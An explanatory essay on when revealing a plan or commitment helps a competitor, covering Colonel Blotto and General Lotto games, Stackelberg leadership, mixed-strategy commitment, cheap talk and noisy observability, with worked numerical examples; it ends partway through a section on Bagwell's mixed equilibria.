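# Revealing a plan to an opponent: when announcing how you will use your resources helps, and when it invites a response

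## The question and the games used to study it

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. One of its long-standing questions is whether a competitor should reveal its plan to an opponent. The competitor may be a firm dividing a budget between markets, a party dividing campaign money between districts, or an army dividing troops between positions. Secrecy has an advantage, because an opponent who knows the plan can choose the most damaging response. But an opponent who sees that the plan is already fixed may decide that the contest is not worth entering and go elsewhere. Economists and control engineers have built models to find out which effect is larger, and for which competitors.

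*When showing your hand pays off* (Chandan, Paarporn and Marden, 2020) gives the example of two firms that compete in several markets. One becomes interested in a new niche market and announces how much it is investing there. Its rival can then judge how much it would have to spend to compete in the niche. It can divert that money from its other markets, or it can leave the niche alone and concentrate on other markets, perhaps against other firms.

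Call the firm with something to reveal the announcer, and the rival who hears it and responds the opponent. If the opponent leaves, the announcer gets the niche, but the money it has put there is missing from its other markets, where the opponent now turns up with its whole budget. If the opponent pays, the announcer loses both the niche and the investment, and can only hope that the expense has weakened the opponent elsewhere. (With just two competitors who value the markets alike, Chandan and colleagues proved, the weaker one never gains by such an announcement.)

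Theorists call each prize a battlefield, whatever it represents. When an opponent can see the force assigned to a battlefield, its only sensible responses are to match that force or withdraw. A smaller force would still lose, and a larger one would use more resources than winning requires. *General Lotto Games with Scouts* (2024), which studies contests in which one side sometimes sees the other's allocation, relies on the same two responses.

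### Commitments, plans and capabilities

The firm's announcement could mean several things. The firm may have already signed the leases and hired the staff, in which case it has made a commitment, a choice it can no longer change when the opponent chooses. In the model that Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021) use in *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games*, the announcer cannot add or remove forces once it has placed them on a battlefield. The opponent doesn't need to judge whether the announcer is sincere, because it can see the forces already in place.

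The firm may instead have only issued a press release, with the budget still unspent. It has then revealed an intention, a plan it can still revise after seeing how the opponent reacts. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when it binds nobody and doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. The opponent has to ask why the firm wants it to know the plan. A firm can also reveal its intentions by accident, and an opponent who reads a stolen memo may learn much more than one who reads a press release.

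Revealing a capability, meaning how many resources a player has or how effective they are, is different from revealing a plan for using them. A firm can disclose how much cash it holds without saying which market it will spend it in. Paarporn and Brown (2022), in *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games*, study an announcer whose budget is either high or low, and an opponent who does not know which and must decide how much force to buy before they compete. Signaling strength can help the announcer in this game because it may persuade the opponent to buy nothing.

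Real cases often mix these. Paarporn and colleagues mention military shows of force as a practical case where revealing helps. An opponent watching a fleet exercise in a disputed strait learns roughly how many ships the other side can send and where some of them are today. The exercise commits the other side to little, because the ships can leave the next day.

### Matching pennies

The case for secrecy is clearest in a very small game. Two players each turn a penny to heads or tails in secret and then show them at the same moment. If the pennies match, the opponent takes both; if they differ, the announcer does. This is a zero-sum game, one in which each player's gain is the other's loss. (A contest over a fixed total prize is a constant-sum game, and the analysis is the same, because a larger share for one side still means a smaller share for the other.)

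A best response is the choice that does best against a given choice by the other player. In matching pennies, the opponent's best response to heads is heads, and the announcer's is tails. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing only its own. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in which each player simply picks a side, because the loser would always have won by picking the other side.

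The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each player chooses at random with set probabilities. If the announcer shows heads half the time, the opponent wins half the rounds whatever the opponent shows, and neither side makes money on average. The opponent can profit from any other odds. If the announcer shows heads 60% of the time, for example, an opponent who notices can show heads every round, winning 60% of rounds and losing 40%, for an average gain of a fifth of a penny per round.

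In matching pennies, an opponent who knows which side of the announcer's coin is up wins every time. The announcer's average result falls from zero to a loss of one penny a round, the worst the game allows. The announcer can safely publish the fifty-fifty odds, because an opponent who knows only the odds can do no better than guess. Publicly committing to one side does not help the announcer, because a commitment can help when the opponent has another prize to pursue, and matching pennies has only one.

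In *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, a survey for control engineers, Paarporn and Marden (2026) trace two properties of two-player constant-sum games to John von Neumann's minimax theorem: every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that payoff whatever the opponent does. In contests over a fixed prize, the equilibrium payoff without an announcement is therefore a single baseline for each player, and an announcement helps if it leads to a higher payoff.

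### The Colonel Blotto game

The French mathematician Émile Borel described the standard model of divided forces in 1921. Two players each have a fixed budget and distribute it over several battlefields at the same time, without seeing the other's choices. The larger force on a battlefield wins it outright, and each player wants to win as much total value as possible. The model's name, the Colonel Blotto game, comes from military research. *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, 1950), a RAND Corporation memorandum, has Colonel Blotto and an unnamed enemy attack a set of hills of different values.

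Suppose a player has 6 units of force to divide, as finely as it likes, among three battlefields of equal value. If an opponent with 6 units learns that the player will put 2 on each, the opponent can leave one battlefield empty, send 3 units to each of the others, and win both. An uneven division does no better. Against 1, 1 and 4, the opponent can abandon the battlefield with 4 and win the other two with a little over 2 units in total. The two smallest parts of a three-way division never add up to more than two thirds of the whole, so an opponent who knows the division can win two battlefields with anything above 4 units, even if it is weaker than the player.

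This is why equilibrium play in Blotto games usually involves randomness. The exception is a player with an overwhelming advantage. With 15 units against 4, it can put 5 on each of the three battlefields, announce this, and still win all three, because the opponent can't put more than 4 on any of them. Secrecy matters when the budgets are close enough for the opponent to exploit what it learns.

The right way to randomise was hard to find because the forces on the separate battlefields must always add up to the budget, so a player cannot draw them independently. Borel and Jean Ville solved the case of equal budgets and three battlefields in 1938, Gross and Wagner extended it to any number of battlefields, and the economist Brian Roberson worked out unequal budgets on three or more battlefields only in 2006. The version with indivisible units, such as whole soldiers, has been harder to solve.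 Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, solved many cases with unequal budgets but left open a middle range, where the weaker side has more than the stronger side's average force per battlefield and less than roughly twice that.

### The General Lotto game

Most of the work on announcements uses an easier related game, General Lotto, in which each budget need hold only on average. A player may sometimes field more than it owns, provided that it fields less at other times to compensate. Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, named and solved the version with whole units. Roger Myerson had already used a version with divisible resources, without the name, in a 1993 article on electoral systems. The looser budget lets a player treat each battlefield separately, and a short formula replaces the difficult mathematics.

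Let the stronger budget be S, the weaker budget W, and the total value of all the battlefields 1. In equilibrium the weaker player expects

W / (2S)

and the stronger player gets the rest, 1 − W / (2S). With equal budgets each side expects half. A player with half its opponent's budget expects a quarter. The number of battlefields does not matter, and neither does the way the value is spread among them. (Chandan and colleagues count a lost battlefield as a negative score instead of zero, so in their article the weaker player's payoff appears as W/S − 1. It is the same result on a different scale.)

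The equilibrium behind the formula can be checked by hand on a single battlefield. The stronger player draws its force at random between 0 and 2S, with every amount equally likely, so its average is S. The weaker player sends nothing with probability 1 − W/S and otherwise draws from the same range, so its average, including the times it sends nothing, is W. It wins half the times it fights, so its overall chance of winning the battlefield is half of W/S, or W / (2S).

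Neither side can improve on this. Against a stronger player who spreads its bids evenly up to 2S, a bid of x wins with probability x / (2S). Each unit of force adds the same chance of winning, so the weaker player does equally well however it arranges its units within that range, and bidding above 2S wastes force. The stronger player wins without using any force whenever the weaker player stays away, and each unit it commits adds the same small amount to its chance of winning. With several battlefields, both players divide their average force in proportion to value, and a unit again adds the same expected value everywhere, so only the total enters the formula.

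The weaker player gives up randomly chosen battlefields because it doesn't have enough resources to compete on all of them. If it spread its resources thinly over every battlefield, it would do no worse as long as the stronger player kept the same strategy. But the stronger player could predict this and outbid it on each battlefield with few resources.

According to Paarporn and Marden, Lotto games give exactly the same payoffs as Blotto games, where players must stay within budget in every play, if the n battlefields are equally valued and the weaker budget is at least 2/n of the stronger one. They also say that Lotto payoffs are generally a good approximation with about ten or more battlefields. However, the approximation overstates the payoff of a very weak player. With 4 units against 15 on three battlefields, the Lotto formula gives the weaker player about 13% of the value, but that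 player gets nothing in the Blotto game.

In both games, a side with 4 units against 6 on three equal battlefields expects to win 4/12 of the value, or one battlefield on average. If the stronger side reveals its whole division in advance, the weaker side can win two battlefields for certain with slightly more than 4 units, which doubles its share. The firm in the niche market fixes its investment in only one market and keeps the rest of its allocation secret.

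### How people play

*An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2011) tested the Blotto game on 128 students at Purdue University. In each round, one player divided 200 tokens among eight boxes and the other divided 120, and whoever put more tokens in a box won it. The budget ratio is 0.6, so in equilibrium the weaker player should win 30% of the boxes and the stronger 70%. The students with 120 tokens won 29% of the boxes, and those with 200 won 71%.

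The pattern of bids was also close to equilibrium, at least when the experimenters pooled all players and rounds. In equilibrium, bids range from 0 to 50 tokens, and the weaker player leaves any given box empty with probability 0.4. Only 0.5% of the students' bids were above 50. The weaker players left some boxes empty, while the stronger ones usually bid on every box. Both chose very low and fairly high bids more often than in equilibrium.

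Individual students were much less random than the pooled figures suggest, and their predictability depended on whether they kept the same opponent. In half the sessions, students faced a new, randomly chosen opponent each round. The stronger players put the same number of tokens in a box as in the previous round 52% of the time, and the weaker players did so 36% of the time. In the other sessions, each student kept one opponent throughout, who could learn such habits, and the figures fell to about 18% and 24%. Changing bids from round to round raised earnings against a fixed opponent but made no measurable difference against new ones. Nobody announced a plan, so the experiment covers only the baseline case, but it does suggest that people take the danger of a known plan seriously when an opponent can use it.

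The same students also played under a softer rule, in which a player's chance of winning a box equalled its share of the tokens there. In equilibrium under this rule, neither player randomizes. Both divide their tokens equally, with the stronger player putting 25 in each box and the weaker putting 15. Knowing this in advance doesn't help an opponent, whose best response is still to divide equally. Revealing a plan does damage in Blotto and Lotto games largely because the larger force wins the whole battlefield, however small its margin.

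## What a known first move is worth

Blotto and Lotto games divide a fixed prize, but in an ordinary market the total profit depends on what the firms do. A firm can sometimes earn more by fixing its decision early and letting its rival see it. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed this in a 1934 book. The announcer, who commits first, is the leader, and the opponent, who sees the commitment and then responds, is the follower. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses the commitment that is best for it, knowing that the follower will make its own best response.

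### Competing on quantity

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make. If they make Q units in total, each unit sells for 12 − Q. A firm that makes q units while its rival makes r earns q(12 − r − q), which is highest when q = (12 − r)/2. So for every extra unit the rival makes, the firm should cut its own output by half a unit.

If the firms choose at the same time, which economists call Cournot competition, each makes 4 units in equilibrium, because 4 is half of 12 − 4. The price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

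If one firm commits first to making q units, the follower makes (12 − q)/2, and the price is also (12 − q)/2. The leader earns q(12 − q)/2, which is highest when q is 6. The follower then makes 3 units, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

The leader gains because the follower responds by producing less. In simultaneous play, an extra unit from one firm lowers the price by 1, but when a leader adds a unit, the price falls by only a half because the follower cuts its own output by half a unit. The leader's profit rises by 2 and the follower's falls by 7, so the two firms together earn less than in simultaneous play. Their customers get 9 units instead of 8, at a lower price.

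All this depends on the leader being unable to change its mind. Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader would prefer to cut its own output to 4.5 and earn 20.25. A follower who expected this would make more than 3, and if both firms could keep revising they would end up back at 4 each. The follower also has to see the commitment. If it doesn't know about the 6 units and makes its usual 4, the price drops to 2 and the leader earns 12, which is worse than not trying to lead. (A follower who sees the leader's output only through noise is a harder case.)

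Many firms can rule out some outputs but cannot commit to an exact one. Suppose a firm signs a contract to supply at least 5 units, then chooses its output at the same time as its rival. It will make exactly 5, the rival will make 3.5, and the firm will earn 17.5, most of what a full leader would get. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, studied leaders who can commit only to a set of actions. They proved that the leader's payoff lies between its Cournot and Stackelberg payoffs if the available sets are ranges that do not overlap. But if the sets overlap or have gaps, the leader can earn less than its lowest Cournot payoff, and so less than it would with no power to commit.

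A first move can also give away information. In *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987), the firms have private information about demand. If the leader produces a lot, the follower can infer that demand is strong and has reason to produce more. The leader therefore reduces its output to make demand look weak, but in equilibrium the follower still works out what the leader knows. Over a wide range of conditions, the follower ends up better off than the leader.

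### Competing on price

Now suppose the firms sell similar but not identical products and choose prices instead of quantities. A firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells 12 − 2p + r units, again at no cost. It earns p(12 − 2p + r), which is highest at p = 3 + r/4. When the rival raises its price by 1, the firm does best to raise its own by 1/4. If they set prices at the same time, each charges 4, sells 8 units and earns 32.

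A leader who charges p knows that the follower will charge 3 + p/4, so it will sell 15 − 1.75p units. The leader's best price is 30/7, or about 4.29, and the follower responds with about 4.07. The leader earns about 32.1 and the follower about 33.2. Both gain, but the follower gains about eight times as much.

van Damme and Hurkens (2004), in *Endogenous price leadership*, give a short proof that identical firms always prefer following to leading in a game like this, and the numbers here show how it works. If both firms charged 4.29, each would earn about 33.06. The follower can improve on that by undercutting slightly, which is why it charges 4.07 and earns 33.15. The undercutting takes customers from the leader, whose profit falls to 32.14. The leader still does better than in simultaneous play, because it could have charged 4 and received exactly the old result.

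This makes it unclear who would volunteer to lead. Van Damme and Hurkens let each firm either set its price early or wait and see what the other does. The firms cannot both wait in equilibrium, since a firm that expects its rival to wait earns more by setting a price early. Either firm can be the sole leader in equilibrium. To choose between these two equilibria, they used risk dominance, which favours the one that is less risky for players who are unsure which to expect. When one firm has lower costs, it leads, because the high-cost firm gains more from following and holds out for longer. In an earlier article they found that the low-cost firm also leads when firms compete on quantity, where leading is the better role, unlike in price competition.

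### Substitutes and complements

The two markets differ in how the follower responds. When one firm makes more units, its rival makes fewer, so economists call their quantities strategic substitutes. Prices are strategic complements, because a firm raises its price when its rival does. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) introduced both terms.

In both markets the leader wants the follower to compete less aggressively, by making fewer units or charging a higher price. When the firms' choices are substitutes, as quantities are here, the leader achieves this by making more units itself, which hurts the follower and leaves the leader earning more than its rival. When choices are complements, as prices are, the leader has to charge a higher price itself. This helps the follower, which earns more than the leader if the firms are similar. Esther Gal-Or proved in 1985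 that, for two identical players, the first mover earns more if the follower's best response falls as the leader's choice rises, and the second mover earns more if that response rises.

According to Dowrick (1986), in *von Stackelberg and Cournot Duopoly*, similar firms will disagree about their roles, because both want to lead when best responses slope down and both want to follow when they slope up. von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proved for a broad class of symmetric games that the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would in simultaneous play. In the first of the two examples, the follower earns 33.2 and the leader 32.1. In the second, the follower earns 9, compared with 16 in simultaneous play.

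Bulow and his colleagues wrote mainly about firms that compete in several markets, like the firm with the niche investment. What a firm does in one market can change its costs in another, and its rivals there will adjust. For instance, a firm that fills its factory with orders for one market finds it more expensive to supply a second. If rivals in the second market choose quantities, they will produce more when the firm supplies less, so an aggressive move that looks profitable in the first market may cost the firm more than it earns there.

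A single contest can also involve both kinds of response. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, studied contests in which each side chooses how much effort to put into winning a prize. In an uneven contest, the favourite fights harder when the underdog does, but the underdog eases off when the favourite fights harder. A favourite who moves first therefore commits more effort than if both sides moved at once, and an underdog who moves first commits less.

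For example, let two firms bid for a contract worth 48 to the favourite and 16 to the underdog. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and neither gets its spending back. In simultaneous play the favourite spends 9 and the underdog 3, for expected profits of 27 and 1. If the favourite visibly commits to its spending first, it does best to spend 16. The underdog then gives up, leaving the favourite with a profit of 32 and the underdog with nothing. If the underdog commits first, it spends 1.33 and the favourite responds with 6.67, so both spend less than in simultaneous play. The expected profits are then 33.3 for the favourite and 1.33 for the underdog, so both firms prefer the underdog to go first.

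### Committing to odds

The firms in these examples commit to a definite number. A leader can sometimes do better by committing to a mixed strategy, so that the follower knows the odds but not the action. A tax office does this if it publishes an audit rate and then picks the files to audit at random.

Suppose an audit always costs the office more than it recovers, and a taxpayer wants to cheat if there will be no audit and pay if there will be one. Each cell in the table gives the office's payoff first and the taxpayer's second.

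| | Taxpayer cheats | Taxpayer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Office doesn't audit | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Office audits | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Whatever the taxpayer does, the office is better off by 1 if it doesn't audit. So if both move at the same time, the office never audits, the taxpayer cheats, and the office gets 2. If the office can commit to an audit, the taxpayer pays and the office gets 3. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, points out for the same game with slightly different numbers that a mere promise to audit would not work. The office would want to break its promise once the taxpayer had paid, so the taxpayer, expecting this, would cheat.

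Committing to always audit is wasteful, because a smaller threat is enough. Let p be the probability that the office doesn't audit. The taxpayer expects p from cheating and 1 − p from paying, so it pays whenever p is below one half. The office then gets 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p, so it wants p to be as large as possible. At p = 0.49 it gets 3.49. At exactly one half the taxpayer is indifferent, and if it still pays, the office gets 3.5. If p is any higher, the taxpayer cheats and the office's payoff drops to 1 + p, which is a little over 1.5 when p is just above one half. Commitment therefore raises the office's payoff by 75%, from 2 to 3.5, even though the office has to audit half the time and auditing is its inferior action. The payoffs in this game are the same as those in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on game theory and machine learning.

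The office has to keep the result of the lottery secret until the taxpayer has decided. A taxpayer that knew the result would pay if it was going to be audited and cheat otherwise. With even odds, the office would then get 2 half the time and 3 the other half, for an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gets from committing to an audit. In general, Conitzer explains, a leader who draws an action at random and then shows it has only made an ordinary commitment to that action, so it can't do better on average than by choosing the best such commitment directly.

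### Why the best mixture never does worse than equilibrium

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that a leader who can commit to any mixture never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The theorem covers games with two players who each have a finite number of actions. The leader must be able to choose any odds it likes and be unable to go back on them, and the follower must see the odds and give a best response. With three or more players, most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions no longer hold.

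Conitzer sketches the main idea of the proof. The leader can commit to its own strategy from any Nash equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is then still a best response, and so is each action that strategy uses. At least one of those actions gives the leader as much as the equilibrium did, so the leader gets at least its Nash payoff if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. Another commitment may give the leader an even higher payoff.

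In most games, the leader doesn't need the follower to break ties in its favor. It can change the odds slightly so that the action it wants is the follower's only best response, as the tax office does when it audits 51% of the time instead of 50%. In a few special games no such adjustment works, and the leader's payoff can fall anywhere in a range, depending on how the follower breaks ties. The worst and best payoffs in that range are at least as good for the leader as its worst and best Nash payoffs, respectively. In almost all games the range is a single number, as von Stengel and Zamir had found in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004).

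The theorem extends to correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice. Conitzer explains this with an argument he and Dmytro Korzhyk published in 2011. The best correlated equilibrium for one player maximises that player's payoff subject to two sets of conditions, one for each player, which ensure that the player wants to follow its recommendation. A leader has already committed to its strategy, so only the follower's conditions remain, and removing conditions can't lower the maximum.

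A best mixture is also fairly easy to compute. For each action of the follower, the leader finds the odds that make that action a best response and, among those, the odds that give the leader the highest payoff. It then chooses the best of these results. Cheating is a best response for the taxpayer when the tax office audits at most half the time, and the office's best result in that range is 2, with no audits. Paying is a best response when the office audits at least half the time, and its best result there is 3.5. Finding the best odds for each action is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large. For Nash equilibria of general two-player games, no known method stays fast as the game grows.

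### How fragile the best mixture is

The leader's best payoff may be secure even when the commitment that produces it is not. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader strictly worse off. Even odds in the tax game are unstable because the taxpayer is indifferent between paying and cheating, but the office gets 3.5 if the taxpayer pays and 1.5 if the taxpayer cheats.

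Bulinski and colleagues proved that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single best commitment, which is stable if it is a definite action and unstable if it is a mixture. As long as the follower's response stays the same, the leader's payoff changes at a constant rate as the leader shifts the odds among its actions. The leader keeps shifting them in the profitable direction until it reaches either a single action or the point where the follower is about to switch. An optimal mixture therefore leaves the follower indifferent, but randomly drawn payoffs will almost never make the leader indifferent at the same point, as stability would require.

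When the leader's payoffs vary widely, the best commitment is rarely a mixture with only a small potential loss. If the payoffs are drawn uniformly from the range between −W and W, and W is large, the probability that the best commitment is a mixture and the potential loss is no more than D is at most proportional to D/W.

The leader can protect itself by moving away from the tie, but it has to decide how far. If the tax office audits 51% of the time, a taxpayer who cheats loses only 0.02, while the office loses 2. People easily make mistakes that small. If the office audits 60% of the time, its payoff when the taxpayer pays falls from 3.49 to 3.4, but a taxpayer who cheats now loses 0.2, ten times as much. Bulinski and colleagues recommend methods that build in such a margin, especially for randomised security patrols. In one of these methods, the leader assumes that the follower will choose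 whichever response hurts the leader most, out of all those within a fixed distance of the follower's best one.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

In a zero-sum or constant-sum game, commitment loses its value, and von Neumann's minimax theorem explains why. Write u(x, y) for the leader's expected payoff when the leader uses the mixture x and the follower uses y. The theorem is

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

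The left side is the most the leader can guarantee itself against any opponent. The middle is the lowest payoff the follower can hold the leader to, whatever the leader does. Both equal v, the value of the game, which is also the leader's payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the leader publishes an optimal mixture, which guarantees it at least v whatever the follower does. The leader can't get more than v either, because the follower has a mixture that holds the leader to at most v, and the follower's best response to the published odds must be at least as good for the follower as that mixture. The leader therefore gets exactly v, so publishing the odds neither helps nor hurts it. This holds even if the follower has several best responses, because responses that are equally good for the follower are equally good for the leader.

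Suppose the leader draws an action from this mixture and shows it. The follower could ignore the action and respond to the odds alone, which would leave the leader with v. It can also choose a best response to each action, which is never worse for the follower and so never better for the leader. On average, the leader therefore gets v or less. It gets exactly v only if one response is best for the follower against every action the leader might draw. A Blotto player with overwhelming force meets this condition because it wins everything whatever the opponent does.

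For example, two political parties compete for five seats, and each campaigns on either taxes or schools. If the leading party runs on taxes, it wins 4 seats when its rival also runs on taxes and 1 when the rival runs on schools. If it runs on schools, it wins 2 seats against taxes and 3 against schools. Its optimal mixture is to run on taxes a quarter of the time and on schools the rest, which wins an average of 2.5 seats against either theme. The rival can hold it to that average by choosing each theme half the time. Here are the leader's average payoffs in this game and in the tax game.

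| What the follower learns | Tax office | Party |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2.5 |
| The leader's best odds | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| The action drawn from those odds | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| The best single action, fixed in advance | 3 | 2 |

The tax office gains from every disclosure in the table. A taxpayer who pays instead of cheating gives the office 2 more, whether or not there is an audit, and the office can use its commitment to bring this about. The party gains from none of the disclosures, because its rival has no choice that would be good for both of them.

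The argument also covers partial announcements, such as a firm's public investment in one of several markets. The follower can still play the mixed strategy that holds the leader to v, whatever the leader reveals or fixes in advance. So a leader, strong or weak, can't gain as long as the follower keeps every option it had before the announcement. If a model only lets the follower match a public force or withdraw from it, the follower loses some of those options, and the minimax theorem alone doesn't rule out a gain.

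## What makes an announcement believed and seen

A leader gains from moving first only if it can't take its commitment back and the follower sees the commitment before choosing. The American economist Thomas Schelling described both requirements in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), as Huck and Müller note in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998).

### Binding oneself

Suppose an army defends a town with a river behind it and a single bridge home. If the opponent stays away, the defender gets 4 and the opponent 0. If the opponent attacks and the defender retreats, the defender gets 1 and the opponent 3. If the defender stands and fights, it gets 0 and the opponent loses 2. If the defender only announces that it will fight, the opponent attacks anyway, because it knows the defender would rather retreat once attacked. If the defender burns the bridge, it would have to fight, so the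 opponent stays away and the defender gets 4 instead of 1.

Burning the bridge works because it removes the option the defender would otherwise have taken. Schelling argued more generally that bargainers can gain strength by giving up freedom of action. But if the opponent doesn't notice the fire and attacks anyway, the defender gets 0, less than if it had left the bridge alone.

Threats and promises commit the announcer to an action they would rather not take, either if the opponent misbehaves (a threat) or if the opponent complies (a promise). Schelling observed that the announcer has to carry out a threat when it fails but a promise when it succeeds, which is a reason to promise no more than necessary. Huge threats also have drawbacks, even though a successful threat never has to be carried out, because opponents find them harder to believe and a misunderstanding could set them off. Schelling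 therefore considered threats that the announcer carries out only with some probability, as the tax office does when it audits half the files. He later added that every threat needs an accompanying promise not to carry it out if the opponent complies, since a man who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop walking.

A player who can't remove its own option to back down can hand the decision to someone else. A negotiator with no authority to make concessions can't back down, and an agent who likes fighting will carry out threats that the employer would drop. A firm can pay its managers by sales instead of profit, which gives them a reason to produce more. A rival may then cut its own output if it sees the contract and trusts that the firm hasn't privately told the managers something else.

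An announcement can commit the person who makes it if he can't receive a reply. In Schelling's example, two parachutists have landed some distance apart and need to meet, but neither wants to walk. If one announces that he will wait where he is, and that his radio can transmit but not receive, the other has to walk. An opponent can defend himself the same way, because nobody can threaten a person who can't receive messages.

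### What talk can convey

Cheap talk does not commit the speaker to anything, so it can work only if the opponent has some reason to believe it. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an informed player can convey through cheap talk when the two players' interests partly agree.

For example, a manufacturer knows the demand for its product, which is between 0 and 100 units, while its supplier knows only that every number in that range is equally likely. The supplier wants to build exactly enough capacity to meet demand, but the manufacturer wants 10 units more, to be safe. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal capacity. If the supplier believed whatever number it heard, the manufacturer would overstate demand by 10. The supplier would learn to subtract 10, the manufacturer would then add 20, and soon the supplier could learn nothing from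 exact figures.

A vaguer statement can be believed. Suppose the manufacturer says only whether demand will be below or above 30. The supplier builds for the middle of the stated range, which is 15 units after "below" and 65 after "above". When demand is exactly 30, the manufacturer would like 40 units, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It prefers 15 at any lower demand and 65 at any higher demand, so it tells the truth.

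An announcer can credibly give more precise information when its interests are closer to the listener's. For example, the manufacturer can credibly distinguish three levels of demand if it wants only 5 extra units, but it can convey nothing if it wants 25 or more. There is always an equilibrium in which the supplier ignores everything it hears. In a contest over a fixed prize, the players' interests are directly opposed, so an announcer can't gain from cheap talk.

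Crawford and Sobel studied talk about facts. In a 1990 article, Robert Aumann asked whether talk about intentions can be informative, even when both players would like to cooperate. Suppose two firms decide separately whether to invest in a joint standard. Each earns 9 if both invest and 7 if neither does. If only one invests, it earns 0 and the other earns 8. Both investing and neither investing are equilibria, but investing is riskier.

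A firm that announces it will invest wants its opponent to invest too, whether or not the announcement is true. The opponent's investment raises the announcer's earnings from 0 to 9 if the announcer invests, and from 7 to 8 if it stays out. The announcer would say the same thing in both cases, so according to Aumann the statement carries no information. The argument fails if a firm that stays out earns only 6 when the other invests, because an announcer that planned to stay out would then want the opponent to stay out too, and would have no reason to lie.

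Joseph Farrell was more optimistic about such statements. If the opponent believes the announcer and invests, the announcer does best to keep its word, which may be reason enough to believe it. In an experiment Gary Charness published in 2000, messages helped players reach the better outcome when the sender wrote the message before choosing an action, but they helped much less when the sender chose first. Aumann's argument casts more doubt on announcements between competitors, because a firm that wants a market to itself would like its rival to stay away whether or not it plans to enter.

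### Tying hands and sinking costs

An announcer can make a statement more credible by creating a penalty for backing down or by spending money it can't recover. In a 1997 article on crises between states, the political scientist James Fearon called the first method tying hands and the second sinking costs. A government ties its hands when, for example, it makes a threat in public, because voters who heard the threat would be angry if it backed down. It sinks costs when, for example, it spends money on mobilising troops, which it can't get back whatever happens.

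A simple example shows the difference. A government holds an island that it values at either 20 or 10, with equal probability, and only the government knows which. A war would cost it 6 and give it an even chance of keeping the island. War is therefore worth 4 to a government that values the island at 20 and −1 to one that values it at 10, which would rather surrender the island and get 0. One opponent in five will challenge the government regardless, and the rest will do so only if they expect it to back down.

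A government that places a high value on the island can prove it by spending so much that a low-value government wouldn't gain by copying it. Copying would save the island four times in five, which is worth 8 to a low-value government, so the signal has to cost 8. The high-value government then expects 8.8 after paying for the signal, and the low-value government gets nothing.

Now suppose the government can instead make a public pledge, and would lose 2 by breaking it. After the pledge, even a low-value government prefers war to backing down, so four opponents in five leave it alone. The high-value government expects 16.8 and the low-value one 7.8. But the chance of war rises from 10% to 20%, because a low-value government now also fights the opponent who challenges regardless.

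Fearon found the same pattern in his more general models, where governments do better on average by tying their hands, despite the greater risk of war. He also found no bluffing in equilibrium, meaning that a government that has sent either kind of signal will fight if challenged. Whether voters impose such penalties is less certain. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011, from a study of American crises, that leaders usually keep their threats vague and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency.

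### Bagwell's game

Even when a leader has bound itself to a plan, the follower still needs to know about it. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) examines a binding commitment that the follower observes slightly unreliably. Its example is a small version of quantity competition, in which the leader may expand and the follower may cut back. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs as follows, with the leader's first:

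| | Follower cuts back | Follower doesn't cut back |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader doesn't expand | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader earns 1 more by not expanding, whatever the follower does. So if both choose at once, the leader doesn't expand, the follower doesn't cut back, and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, it cuts back only if the leader expands. The leader then gets 5 by expanding and 4 by not expanding, so it expands.

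Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time. Then there is no equilibrium in which the leader always expands. In equilibrium, each player correctly anticipates the other's strategy, so the follower would expect the leader to expand. If a report said otherwise, the follower would conclude that it was false and cut back anyway. But if the follower cuts back after either report, the leader does better by not expanding, which earns 6 instead of 5.

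Suppose instead that the leader never expands, and the follower dismisses any report of an expansion and never cuts back. The leader then gets 3 from expanding and 4 from not expanding, so it has no reason to change. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomisation), and its outcome is the same as if nobody had moved first.

The argument holds even if only one report in a million is false, because a follower who is certain of the leader's strategy will treat any report that contradicts it as an error. With perfect observation, a report that the leader hasn't expanded can't be a mistake, so the follower has to act on it. Bagwell proved that whenever the follower has a single best response to each action, and any report can follow any action, the pure equilibria of the noisy game have the same outcomes as those of the simultaneous game.

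### A leader who is slightly unpredictable

Bagwell noted that his example also has mixed-strategy equilibria. In one, with 1% noise, the leader expands 99% of the time. The follower always cuts back when it hears of an expansion, and cuts back 49% of the time when it hears there was none.

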